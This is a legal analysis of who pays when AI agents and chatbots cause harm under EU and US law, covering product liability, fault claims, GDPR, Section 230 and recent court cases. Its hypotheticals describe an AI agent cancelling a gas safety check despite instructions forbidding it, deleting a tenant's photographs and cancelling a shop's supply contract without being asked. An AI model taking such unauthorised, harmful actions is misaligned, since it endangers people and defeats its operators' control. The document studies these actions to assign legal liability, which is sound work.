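The model itself must also be defective. Article 11(1)(f) gives a component maker a defence if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The US firm would point out that its model only returns text, and that the Irish firm connected the text to a real calendar with no approval step.

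The Irish firm's standing instructions might decide the point. If they let the model choose how to resolve clashes, the fault lies mainly in the agent's design. If they prohibited cancelling a safety check and the model cancelled one anyway, the tenant has a much better case against the US firm. The US firm could still argue that a careful builder would not rely on a written instruction alone for gas safety.

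If a customer instead connects a model of its own choice, the Irish firm might not be liable for a defect in that model. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making the connection possible or by recommending certain brands. The tenant could still sue the model's maker if the model is a product.

### Joint liability, contracts and time limits

Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can recover the full amount from whichever is easiest to sue. That company can then seek a share from the others under national law. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's program as a component can agree in advance not to seek a share from that company. Such an agreement does not affect the victim's claim.

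If the agent was defective, the Irish firm owes the tenant the full sum even if a third party also contributed to the harm, for instance if the letting agency ignored a warning from the engineer. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the firm's liability, for instance if the tenant took the battery out of a carbon monoxide alarm.

Article 15 prevents a company from excluding or limiting its liability to an injured person by contract. ActuIA contrasts the new rules with the bank JPMorgan's approach of leaving customers to bear the losses of its AI agent. A contract term that does this could still be valid for lost money, which the directive does not cover, but not for a poisoning. The ban protects only the injured person, so the Irish firm can still pass the cost on to the Lyon agency by contract, as far as national law allows.

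The tenant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The period therefore cannot end before March 2030, and it may end later if it takes months to discover the Irish firm's part.

A separate ten-year limit runs from the date the product reached the market, so for this agent it would end in January 2037. The limit extends to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, but a minor update does not. The period may therefore never end for a hosted agent that is repeatedly modified in substantial ways.

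### What the tenant, the shop and the applicant can recover

The figures assume that the tenant proves a defect and causation, that all 60,000 euros counts as loss from the injury, and that French law gives full effect to the directive.

| Loss in Lyon | Amount | Recoverable under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's poisoning | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Restoring the tenant's private photographs | €2,000 | €2,000 |
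| Shop's lost income | €40,000 | €0 |
| Applicant's rejection | No figure | €0 |
| Total | €102,000 | €62,000 |

The directive could thus cover about 61% of the night's financial losses. The boiler and the photographs are separate claims, so the tenant might win one and lose the other. The claim for the photographs may be easier, since the tenant needs no gas expert to show that the agent deleted them.

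If the tenant had sold some of the photographs as a freelance photographer, the tenant could not recover the 2,000 euros for those files. If a court found the tenant 20% responsible for the poisoning, the award for the poisoning would fall to 48,000 euros and the total to 50,000.

If the tenant collects the full 62,000 euros from the Irish firm, and a court later attributes a quarter of the harm to the US firm's defective model, the Irish firm could recover 15,500 euros and would bear the remaining 46,500. If the US firm proves that the fault lay in the agent's design, the Irish firm bears the full amount. If the Irish firm is insolvent and the US firm has a defence, the tenant may get nothing. Article 8(5) allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to.

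### Which countries are ready

Germany published its act on 27 October, about six weeks before the deadline of 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had already finished. Eversheds Sutherland's November article lists only Hungary and Croatia as complete, so its count is too low.

Most of the other member states look likely to be late. Around September, Reed Smith counted twelve states with draft laws, including Germany, and seven that had taken only initial steps, including France and Ireland. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. According to Matheson, Ireland's government still expects to meet the deadline, although it has no draft yet.

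The directive generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, but differences are appearing. Finland and Sweden propose to let claimants use the presumption for complex cases without showing that their difficulties are "excessive", which may go beyond what the directive allows. Denmark wants to keep its own fault-based rules for distributors alongside the new ones.

French law matters more than Irish law to the tenant in Lyon because, under the EU's Rome II Regulation, a product claim usually follows the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product is also sold there. Sacha Houlié, a member of parliament, asked the justice minister in December 2025 about the timetable for transposing the directive (Houlié, in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*), and the ministry consulted the Paris Bar on a draft in February 2026. In early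 November, Eversheds Sutherland still listed France among the states that had reported no significant progress.

If France implements the new directive late, the tenant cannot rely on it against the Irish firm. French courts would have to apply the existing strict liability rules, which come from the 1985 directive and which Kowalski (2026) locates in Articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code. They would have to read those rules in line with the new directive as far as the wording allows. The claim for the poisoning could survive if the court accepts that a hosted agent is a product, but the tenant could not count on the new presumptions. The claim for the photographs would be much less certain. A tenant in Munich with the same injury could rely on the new German act.

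## Fault claims in Europe after the abandoned AI Liability Directive

The shop and the rejected applicant in Lyon have no claim under the Product Liability Directive, and the tenant cannot use it against the letting agency. All three can still bring fault claims under national law. The EU has no common fault rules for AI, so claims over the same night's events could have different outcomes in Lyon, Munich and Milan.

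### What a claimant has to prove

Under Article 1240 of the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage to another person must compensate it. The claimant must prove the fault, the damage and the causal link between them. German law is broadly similar, but section 823(1) of its Civil Code protects only certain interests, such as health and property, so a purely financial loss is usually not enough. French law has no such list, so a French court could compensate a shop for a purely financial loss of 40,000 euros. A shop in Munich with the same loss would need to find an exception to the German rule.

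To prove that the Irish firm was careless, the shop has to show what a careful firm would have done differently, but the Irish firm holds most of the evidence. The cancellation itself is weak evidence of carelessness, because even a carefully built agent can make a mistake.

Causation has two links. The firm's carelessness must have led the agent to cancel the contract, and the cancellation must have led to the loss. The supplier can give ordinary evidence about the second link, but the first is much harder to prove. If the firm skipped a test, it can argue that the agent would have passed and still cancelled the contract. Running the agent again may not settle the matter, since its behaviour can vary.

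Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, writes for the think tank CEPA that people harmed by AI lack access to logs, model documentation and system updates. Zenner argues that valid claims either never reach a court or turn into years of argument over disclosure and expert evidence.

Under Article 145 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, a judge can order measures to preserve evidence before any trial if the applicant has a legitimate reason. The shop could seek such an order before the Irish firm deletes its logs, although it would be easier to enforce one against the agency in Lyon than against a company in Ireland.

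### What the withdrawn directive would have changed

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have left national fault rules in place and added two measures to help claimants.

First, the directive would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it, if the claimant made a plausible case and had already tried to get the evidence in other ways. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

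The second was a presumption that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did or failed to do. To rely on it, the claimant had to prove a breach of a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, show that the breach had probably influenced the system, and prove that the system's output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could always rebut the presumption.

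The directive's right to evidence and its presumption would have done little for the shop. The agent's work on contracts is not high-risk, so the shop could not have used the right to evidence, and without evidence it could hardly have proved the breach that the presumption required.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was dropping the proposed AI Liability Directive and completed the withdrawal later that year. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Commission cited a lack of agreement among stakeholders. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the decision was also part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

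### The dispute in the European Parliament

In a debate on a global framework for AI on 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring back AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to propose it again. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the July amendments to the AI Act, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in that Act, parts of which do not yet apply.

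The withdrawn directive was about fault, whereas Van Sparrentak's comparison of harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home concerns strict product liability, under which the manufacturer has to pay. The directive's absence matters more to people like the shop's owner.

Kokalari's answer has a larger gap, because the AI Act gives victims no right to damages. A better argument for waiting would be that nobody yet knows how many victims the new product rules will leave without a remedy.

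The centre-right is divided too. Zenner, who works for Axel Voss, a member of Kokalari's political group, also calls the withdrawal a mistake, though in a personal capacity. Zenner is partly concerned for the small European firms that build on AI developers' models. Developers can use contract terms to push liability onto these firms, which also have to deal with different fault rules in each member state. Zenner wants EU rules against such unfair terms, and the 2022 proposal had none.

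### Italy's own rules

Italy's Legislative Decree 160 of 2026 has been in force since 30 September. Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* describes it as partly a response to the withdrawal of the European proposal. As Mondaq explains, the decree gives people who claim damages for the use of an AI system better means of proving their case, whether or not their claim is based on a contract. It does not introduce strict liability.

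A court can order the other party, or a third party, to disclose evidence specifically relevant to how the system works, such as logs, technical documentation, risk management records and information on human oversight. The claimant must first present facts and evidence that make the claim plausible, including the link between the system's output and the damage. The court can protect trade secrets.

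If a party to the case withholds the AI Act documentation that the decree specifies without justification, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If the party unjustifiably withholds other evidence, the court may draw inferences against it. A third party that refuses without justification risks only a penalty of 1,500 to 10,000 euros, which a large model company might prefer to pay.

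The decree also has courts presume causation. If damage derives from a breach of an AI Act duty, the court presumes that the breach caused it unless the defendant proves otherwise. Mondaq and Studio Cataldi's *IA* both summarise the rule this way, but it sounds circular, since damage that "derives from" a breach was already caused by it. Courts will presumably require the claimant to prove the breach, the damage and some plausible connection between them.

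Finally, the decree lets victims sue a company's liability insurer directly, up to the limit of the policy, provided they include the company in the case. A prospective claimant can ask the company whether it has liability insurance, and the company must name the insurer and give the policy details within 30 days. The insurer can raise any defence under the policy that predates the event, and can recover money from the company afterwards. A direct claim helps if the company is insolvent, but not if it has no policy or its policy excludes AI.

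| | Withdrawn EU directive | Italian Decree 160/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems subject to disclosure | High-risk systems only | Any AI system whose use caused the damage |
| If a defendant refuses | Court presumes a breach of its duty of care | Court may treat the allegations as admitted or draw inferences |
| Presumed causal link | From the defendant's fault to the system's output | From a breach of the AI Act to the damage |
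| Direct claim against insurers | No | Yes, up to the policy limit |
| Status in December 2026 | Never adopted; withdrawn in 2025 | In force |

A shop in Milan with the same loss would be better off than the one in Lyon, mainly because it could get the logs. The presumption of causation would help it less, because the AI Act's high-risk duties do not cover the agent's work on contracts. The shop might argue that the agent e-mailed the supplier without disclosing that it was an AI, in breach of Article 50. The Irish firm could rebut the presumption by showing that the supplier would have accepted the cancellation even if the agent had disclosed this.

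Italy has also implemented the Product Liability Directive, in a decree published on 21 November. According to Innovation Post's *Prodotti difettosi, ecco come cambiano le regole sulla responsabilità dei fabbricanti*, that regime does not cover businesses' own losses, which remain under ordinary contract and fault law. The Milan shop would therefore need to rely on Decree 160.

### When a breach of the AI Act counts as fault

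The AI Act gives victims no damages claim because its drafters designed it as a market safety law for public authorities to enforce. But a breach of the Act can help a claimant under national law.

In France, breaking a legal duty is normally a fault in itself, so the claimant need not show that a careful company would have acted differently. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code makes a person liable for breaking a law that is meant to protect others. This liability can also cover lost money if the law aims to prevent that kind of loss. No court has settled which AI Act duties qualify under this section. The duty to arrange human oversight is a good candidate for claims by an injured tenant or an applicant who suffers discrimination, because it aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The shop would have trouble finding any duty in the Act that aims to protect its income.

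Even if a breach is proven, a court must still decide whether it caused the harm. If the Lyon agency had failed to train its staff on the agent, it could argue that training would have changed nothing because all of them were asleep.

Compliance with the AI Act does not prove that a company was careful, because the Act doesn't address every danger. Under Italy's decree, even certified compliance does not by itself exclude liability.

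### Why hosting is a defence only for other people's content

A company that runs servers might answer a claim with Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, which exempts it from liability for information it stores for a customer, as long as it does not know that the content or activity is illegal. In a damages claim, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps the exemption only if it acts quickly to remove or block the material. A court may still order an exempt company to end an infringement.

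The exemption exists because a company that stores millions of people's posts did not write them and cannot check them all in advance. Recital 18 of the regulation therefore limits the exemption to companies that play a neutral, technical role. Discussing AI search summaries in Adnkronos' *L’AI di Google 'ruba' clic ai siti?*, the Italian lawyer Gianpaolo Locurto likewise argues that the exemption presupposes a neutral and passive host.

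On that reasoning, the Irish firm cannot rely on the exemption for a cancellation notice that its own agent wrote. The cloud host has a much better claim to neutrality, since it stores the Irish firm's program and data on request. However, Article 6 concerns liability for stored information, and the shop's complaint is about an act. The host may not need the exemption, because it is hard to see what it did carelessly. (American law has a different immunity, Section 230, with its own disputes about AI output.)

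### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

The clearest European decision on this point so far is the 28 May judgment of LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts.

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested a search for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". The search produced an AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary results, which answered "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to companies with which the publisher had no connection. The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February, by e-mail and then through Google's online form. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

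Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and had to act only on an obvious violation. The court rejected this for several reasons:

- The summary was Google's own content. It evaluated the sources in its own words and structure, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained.
- Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, so it had to answer for the results.
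- Google could at least compare the summary with its sources, whereas a search engine cannot investigate every page it links to.
- People need search results to use the internet, but they do not need AI summaries.
- The victims could not sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the false claims.

Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. A publisher is liable for a false statement on the front page if the statement makes sense on its own.

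The court banned most of the statements and refused Google the exemption in the Digital Services Act. It ordered Google to stop through an interim injunction, which does not require fault under German law, and awarded no damages. If Google disobeys, it faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No appeal decision seems to have followed by early December.

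Other German courts disagree about how far to go. In September 2025, a Hamburg court also attributed an AI Overview to Google, but required it to react only once the victim had shown specifically that a statement was false, as etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports. The Munich court left open whether a company must check its summaries before anyone complains, since Google had received complaints. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court refused to treat such summaries as the search company's own statements. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin court thought users understood them as summaries of other websites. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings do not contradict each other directly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may soon address the issue in an appeal from Hamm, in a case about unfair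 competition, according to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

Vetrugno expects the principle to reach any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. With an agent, it is less clear which company that is. The Munich court's argument about control suggests it is the Irish firm, which builds and runs the agent. But the court also asked how a reasonable reader would understand the text, and a supplier who receives a cancellation from the letting agency's account will assume the agency sent it.

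A duty to react after a complaint also helps the shop less than the publisher. Google could limit the damage by removing a false summary, but the shop had lost its contract before anyone could complain.

### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, including both financial loss and non-material damage such as distress. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the claimant must prove actual damage and a causal link to the breach, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

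The Court of Justice reads Article 82 of the GDPR as presuming fault, so the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. The company has to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In *juris*, decided in April 2024, the Court held that a company cannot escape liability simply by blaming someone who acted under its authority. The same would presumably apply to a company that blames its software.

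Claims under the GDPR are mainly against the controller, the company that decides why and how to process the data. A processor is liable only if it broke a GDPR duty specific to processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If several companies are responsible for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

The tenant could also recover the 2,000 euros for the deleted photographs under Article 82, if the photographs showed identifiable people. The agency had to protect personal data in its accounts against accidental loss. This claim does not depend on when France implements the Product Liability Directive.

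### The shop and the applicant in Lyon

The GDPR protects only natural persons, as the Munich court noted when it ruled out a claim by the publisher, so it does not help a company-owned shop. Even a sole trader would struggle to present a lost supply contract as a data protection problem. The shop has to rely on French contract and fault law.

If the shop had hired the letting agency to manage its premises, it would normally have to sue the agency under that contract. Without a contract, the shop could argue that the agency was careless to let an AI agent run overnight with the power to cancel other people's contracts. That argument is strong if the agency knew about the power, but much weaker if the Irish firm had sold the agent for diaries and repairs without warning the agency about it.

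French law gives the shop an unusual way to claim against the Irish firm. In most countries, an outsider cannot rely on a promise in someone else's contract. Since 2006, however, France's Court of Cassation has let an outsider base a fault claim on a breach of contract between two other parties if the breach caused the outsider's loss. If the Irish firm had promised the agency that the AI agent would act only on instructions, the shop could rely on the breach of that promise instead of proving carelessness. In July 2024, the court held that the defendant in such a claim can rely on the limits in the contract. If the firm's terms capped its liability at 3,000 euros, the shop might recover only that much of its 40,000-euro loss. A clause choosing Irish law for the contract could further complicate the claim.

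Any defendant would also ask why the shop did not hold the supplier to the contract. If the cancellation was not binding, the shop would have to explain why it could not have avoided the loss.

The rejected applicant has a better claim but a smaller loss. The rejection looks like a breach of the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, and the agency, as the probable controller, would have to prove that it was not responsible. The applicant still has to prove damage. Suppose they had to rent another flat for 150 euros more a month, or 1,800 euros over a year. If four equally suitable people had applied for the first flat, a French court might treat the loss as a lost chance and award a quarter of that sum, or 450 euros, plus an amount for distress, and a lawyer could easily cost more than the total award.

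## Injury claims in the United States: product, negligence and immunity

The tenant in Denver suffered the same poisoning as the tenant in Lyon but has no equivalent of the Product Liability Directive. American injury claims depend mostly on state tort law, which covers wrongs other than breach of contract and which judges have largely developed case by case. The same claim can therefore succeed in one state and fail in another, and few courts have dealt with AI.

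### Why it matters whether the agent is a product

Strict liability covers defective products but generally not services. If a Colorado court classified the hosted agent as a service, the tenant would have to prove negligence, meaning careless conduct that causes harm.

Many states follow section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of tort law. Section 402A lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define "product". The Restatement (Third) counts tangible goods as products, along with other things, such as electricity, that are distributed and used in a similar enough way to tangible goods.

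Courts disagree about whether apps are products, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). In 2023, a California state court found that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court in California compared some functions of social media platforms to tangible goods. In 2022, a Florida court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. The claimant alleged that a driver distracted by the app had hit them.

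Florida's highest court has also extended strict liability to companies that lease out products, and has allowed foreseeable bystanders to sue. A subscription to a hosted agent is rather like a lease and the tenant rather like a bystander, but a Colorado court would not have to follow these decisions.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

American law usually divides defects into three kinds:

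- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a loose wire in one oven. The maker is liable however careful it was.
- A design defect affects every item. In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.
- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

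Strict liability claims about design and warnings depend largely on what was reasonable, so they are closer to negligence claims than their name implies. Persuading a court that the agent is a product would therefore help the tenant less than one might expect.

The tenant's best claim is probably for defective design. The Irish firm could have required approval before the agent cancelled a safety check, which is a plausible alternative design. A failure-to-warn claim is weaker because the tenant would have to show that the letting agency would have read the warning and acted on it.

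Manufacturing defects are harder to identify in software, since every customer normally runs the same program. Suppose the Irish firm's instructions prohibited the agent from cancelling safety checks and it cancelled one anyway. The tenant could argue that this departed from the intended design, which would make the firm's care irrelevant. The firm would answer that occasional disobedience is a known property of language models and therefore part of the design. Claimants are already trying this theory. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a woman alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images, and her complaint alleges all three kinds of defect, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). She sued the chatbot's maker but not the users who had asked for the images.

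### What Garcia v. Character Technologies decided

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional and real people, and later died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, this was the first case to allege bodily injury from interacting with an AI chatbot.

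In May 2025, the court ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. The ruling therefore did not establish that the app was defective or caused the death.

The court treated the app as a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, but not as far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about several design choices:

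- The app did not confirm users' ages.
- It had no mechanism for reporting problems.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.
- The characters imitated human mannerisms, such as stuttering.

In the court's view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

This distinction should be easier to apply to the boiler case, because the tenant would be complaining about the agent's ability to change a calendar without approval, rather than about an idea.

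The defendants also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, reads this as a sign that the court was uncomfortable with the question. A later court could well decide it differently.

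The claims against Google matter for model suppliers and cloud hosts. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and supplied specialised computing power that the app needed to become a product. The court allowed two claims against Google to continue, one as the maker of a defective component and one for aiding the other company's wrongdoing. The second claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance, and routine business services do not count as substantial assistance. The host in the Denver case is much safer from liability than Google was because it rents out ordinary servers and knows nothing about boilers.

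The court dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the others proceed, including negligence and failure to warn. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

### Raine v. OpenAI and other later cases

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, claim that ChatGPT had a defective design and lacked adequate warnings. They make each claim under both strict liability and negligence. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, the parents argue that ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary customer would expect.

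OpenAI disputes causation. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help and that Raine had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

On 3 February 2026, a California Superior Court judge coordinated *Raine* with similar lawsuits in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the total at twelve. Coordination groups related cases but does not decide whether OpenAI is liable. *Raine* seems to have had no verdict by early December.

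Two rulings from April 2026 concern people whom a ChatGPT user harmed or threatened. One involves Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after conversations with ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit by Soelberg's estate because of a separate case in state court. The judge refused because the state case might not resolve all the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). The judge did not decide who was at fault.

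In the other case, a woman said that her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and give his chat logs to the woman's lawyers. She got the order within about a week of suing, even though the account was not hers. A court might not act as quickly for the Denver tenant, who faces no continuing danger, but the order suggests that an outsider can get records from a company that hosts an AI system.

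### Negligence, element by element

In an October discussion reported in *Panel* (Keith, 2026), Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, explained how ordinary negligence law could apply to AI agents. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognised injury. Foreseeability affects several of these elements.

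**Duty.** In *Garcia*, the court found a basis for a duty under Florida law because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. Colorado courts weigh similar factors, including the likelihood of injury and the cost of preventing it. The Irish firm probably owes the tenant a duty because it built the agent and still runs it. The US firm has a stronger argument that it owes no duty, because it does not control which calendars other companies connect to its model.

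**Reasonable precaution.** Under a well-known formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), failing to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose an approval step for safety checks would cost each of the Irish firm's 2,000 customers 10 euros a year in staff time, so the total burden (B) is 20,000 euros. If the step would prevent a 50% yearly chance of a poisoning that causes 60,000 euros of harm, the expected loss (P × L) is 30,000 euros. That is more than B, so leaving the step out was careless. If the chance was 25%, P × L is 15,000 euros and leaving it out was reasonable. Juries rarely do this calculation, but it shows how much depends on a probability that nobody may know for a new kind of software. Records of earlier cancellations at other agencies would be the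 best evidence of that probability.

**Foreseeability.** The tenant usually has to show only that a careful company would have expected harm of the same general kind, not that anyone could have predicted this particular cancellation. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise disputes the common claim that AI's unpredictability defeats causation. In 2027, the builder of an agent can hardly claim that nobody knew agents sometimes do things their users never requested. It could more plausibly argue that it did not expect calendars to contain safety checks, but that argument is weak if it sells the agent to letting agencies.

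**Causation.** As under the EU directive, the tenant must prove that the inspection would have prevented the poisoning. The harm must also be closely enough connected to the careless act. The Irish firm could blame the letting agency for not checking its diary the next morning, but a foreseeable later mistake by someone else does not normally end a company's liability.

**Damage.** Carbon monoxide poisoning clearly qualifies. The photographs are less certain, because American courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

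A tenant who wins may still not recover the full 60,000 euros. In Colorado, each defendant generally pays only its own share of the fault, whereas under the EU directive the victim can collect the full sum from any liable company. If a Colorado jury assigned 50% of the fault to the Irish firm, 30% to the Denver agency and 20% to the US firm, they would owe 30,000, 18,000 and 12,000 euros. If the Irish firm were insolvent, the tenant could collect at most 30,000 euros from the other two.

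### The economic loss rule and the Denver shop

The shop lost 40,000 euros but suffered no injury or property damage. American negligence law usually does not compensate pure economic loss, and Section 402A covers only physical harm to people and property.

One reason is that financial losses can spread almost without limit. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued for lost income. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Another reason is that businesses can often protect themselves through contracts or insurance.

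One exception is *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), in which the same court let a restaurant sue a contractor whose delays had kept it closed, although the two had no contract. The work was meant to affect that restaurant in particular, and the loss was easy to foresee.

Under Colorado's version of the rule, stated in *Town of Alma v. AZCO Construction* (2000), someone who suffers only financial loss from a breach of a contractual duty cannot sue in tort unless tort law imposes an independent duty of care. A shop that had hired the letting agency would therefore normally have to sue under that contract, as in Lyon.

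A shop with no such contract falls outside the wording of *Alma*, but it must still persuade a court that the Irish firm had a duty to protect a stranger's income. It could point out that the agent harmed one identifiable business, not a whole neighbourhood. The firm would answer that an agent with access to e-mail can affect anyone's contracts, so the duty would have no clear limit. Any prediction of how a Colorado court would rule is speculative, but the shop would probably lose. A claim for intentional interference with its contract would probably fail too, because nobody at any of the companies meant to interfere.

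| Loss in Denver | Most promising claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's poisoning, €60,000 | Design defect or negligence | Proving causation; collecting each company's share |
| Tenant's photographs, €2,000 | Negligence | Data may not count as property |
| Shop's lost income, €40,000 | Breach of contract, if it had hired the agency | Economic loss rule, if it had not |
| Applicant's rejection | Housing discrimination, if the score was discriminatory | No general right to compensation for an unfair score |

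### Does Section 230 protect what a model produces?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute from 1996, bars courts from treating a company that runs an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A social network is therefore usually not liable for a user's defamatory post.

The immunity does not cover a company's own content. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of that information.

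Supporters of immunity for AI companies argue that a model builds its answers from text other people wrote, in response to a user's request. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other websites, and an AI summary could be seen as a more elaborate extract. Supporters also fear that companies would withdraw useful tools if they were liable for every sentence.

The argument against Section 230 immunity is that a model composes new sentences, so its company is at least partly responsible for creating them. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, the legislators who wrote the law, have both said that it does not cover generative AI. Their reading seems better, especially if a false claim appears in none of the model's sources. The Munich court reasoned similarly about Google's AI summaries.

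Section 230 applies even less well to an agent's actions than to its text. The tenant's complaint is that the Irish firm's product cancelled a safety check, which does not treat the firm as a publisher. Courts have allowed some claims about the design of online services. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims about addictive features on TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). An agent's builder might still raise Section 230 as a defence if the agent had only forwarded another person's message.

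### Enforcement without an injured claimant

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even if no victim sues. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

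At the panel Keith describes, Rieke said that these rules target a company's conduct: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." The agent's cancellation of the safety check supports a finding of unfairness because the tenant could not have avoided it. But the FTC would be more likely to act if the Irish firm's agents had cancelled many checks.

Victims cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the agency's power to recover money for them is limited. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that one of the main provisions the agency uses to sue in federal court does not allow it to recover consumers' losses.

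State attorneys general enforce similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. If the states win, the court could order OpenAI to change its product or pay penalties, but penalties paid to the states would not compensate injured people.

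### The AI LEAD Act and the CLAIM Act draft

Neither of these proposals is law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker.

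The bill would classify AI systems as products, ending the dispute over whether they are products or services. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for their own or someone else's use. This definition clearly includes both the Irish firm and the US firm.

Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* sets out the main rules:

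- Developers could be liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or under strict liability. A design claim would require proof of a reasonable alternative.
- Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system without permission or intentionally misused it. A court could dismiss them from the case if the developer was available, solvent and within its jurisdiction.
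- Individuals and attorneys general could sue in federal court within four years, even over harm that happened before the bill became law.
- Contract terms that waived users' rights or unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable.

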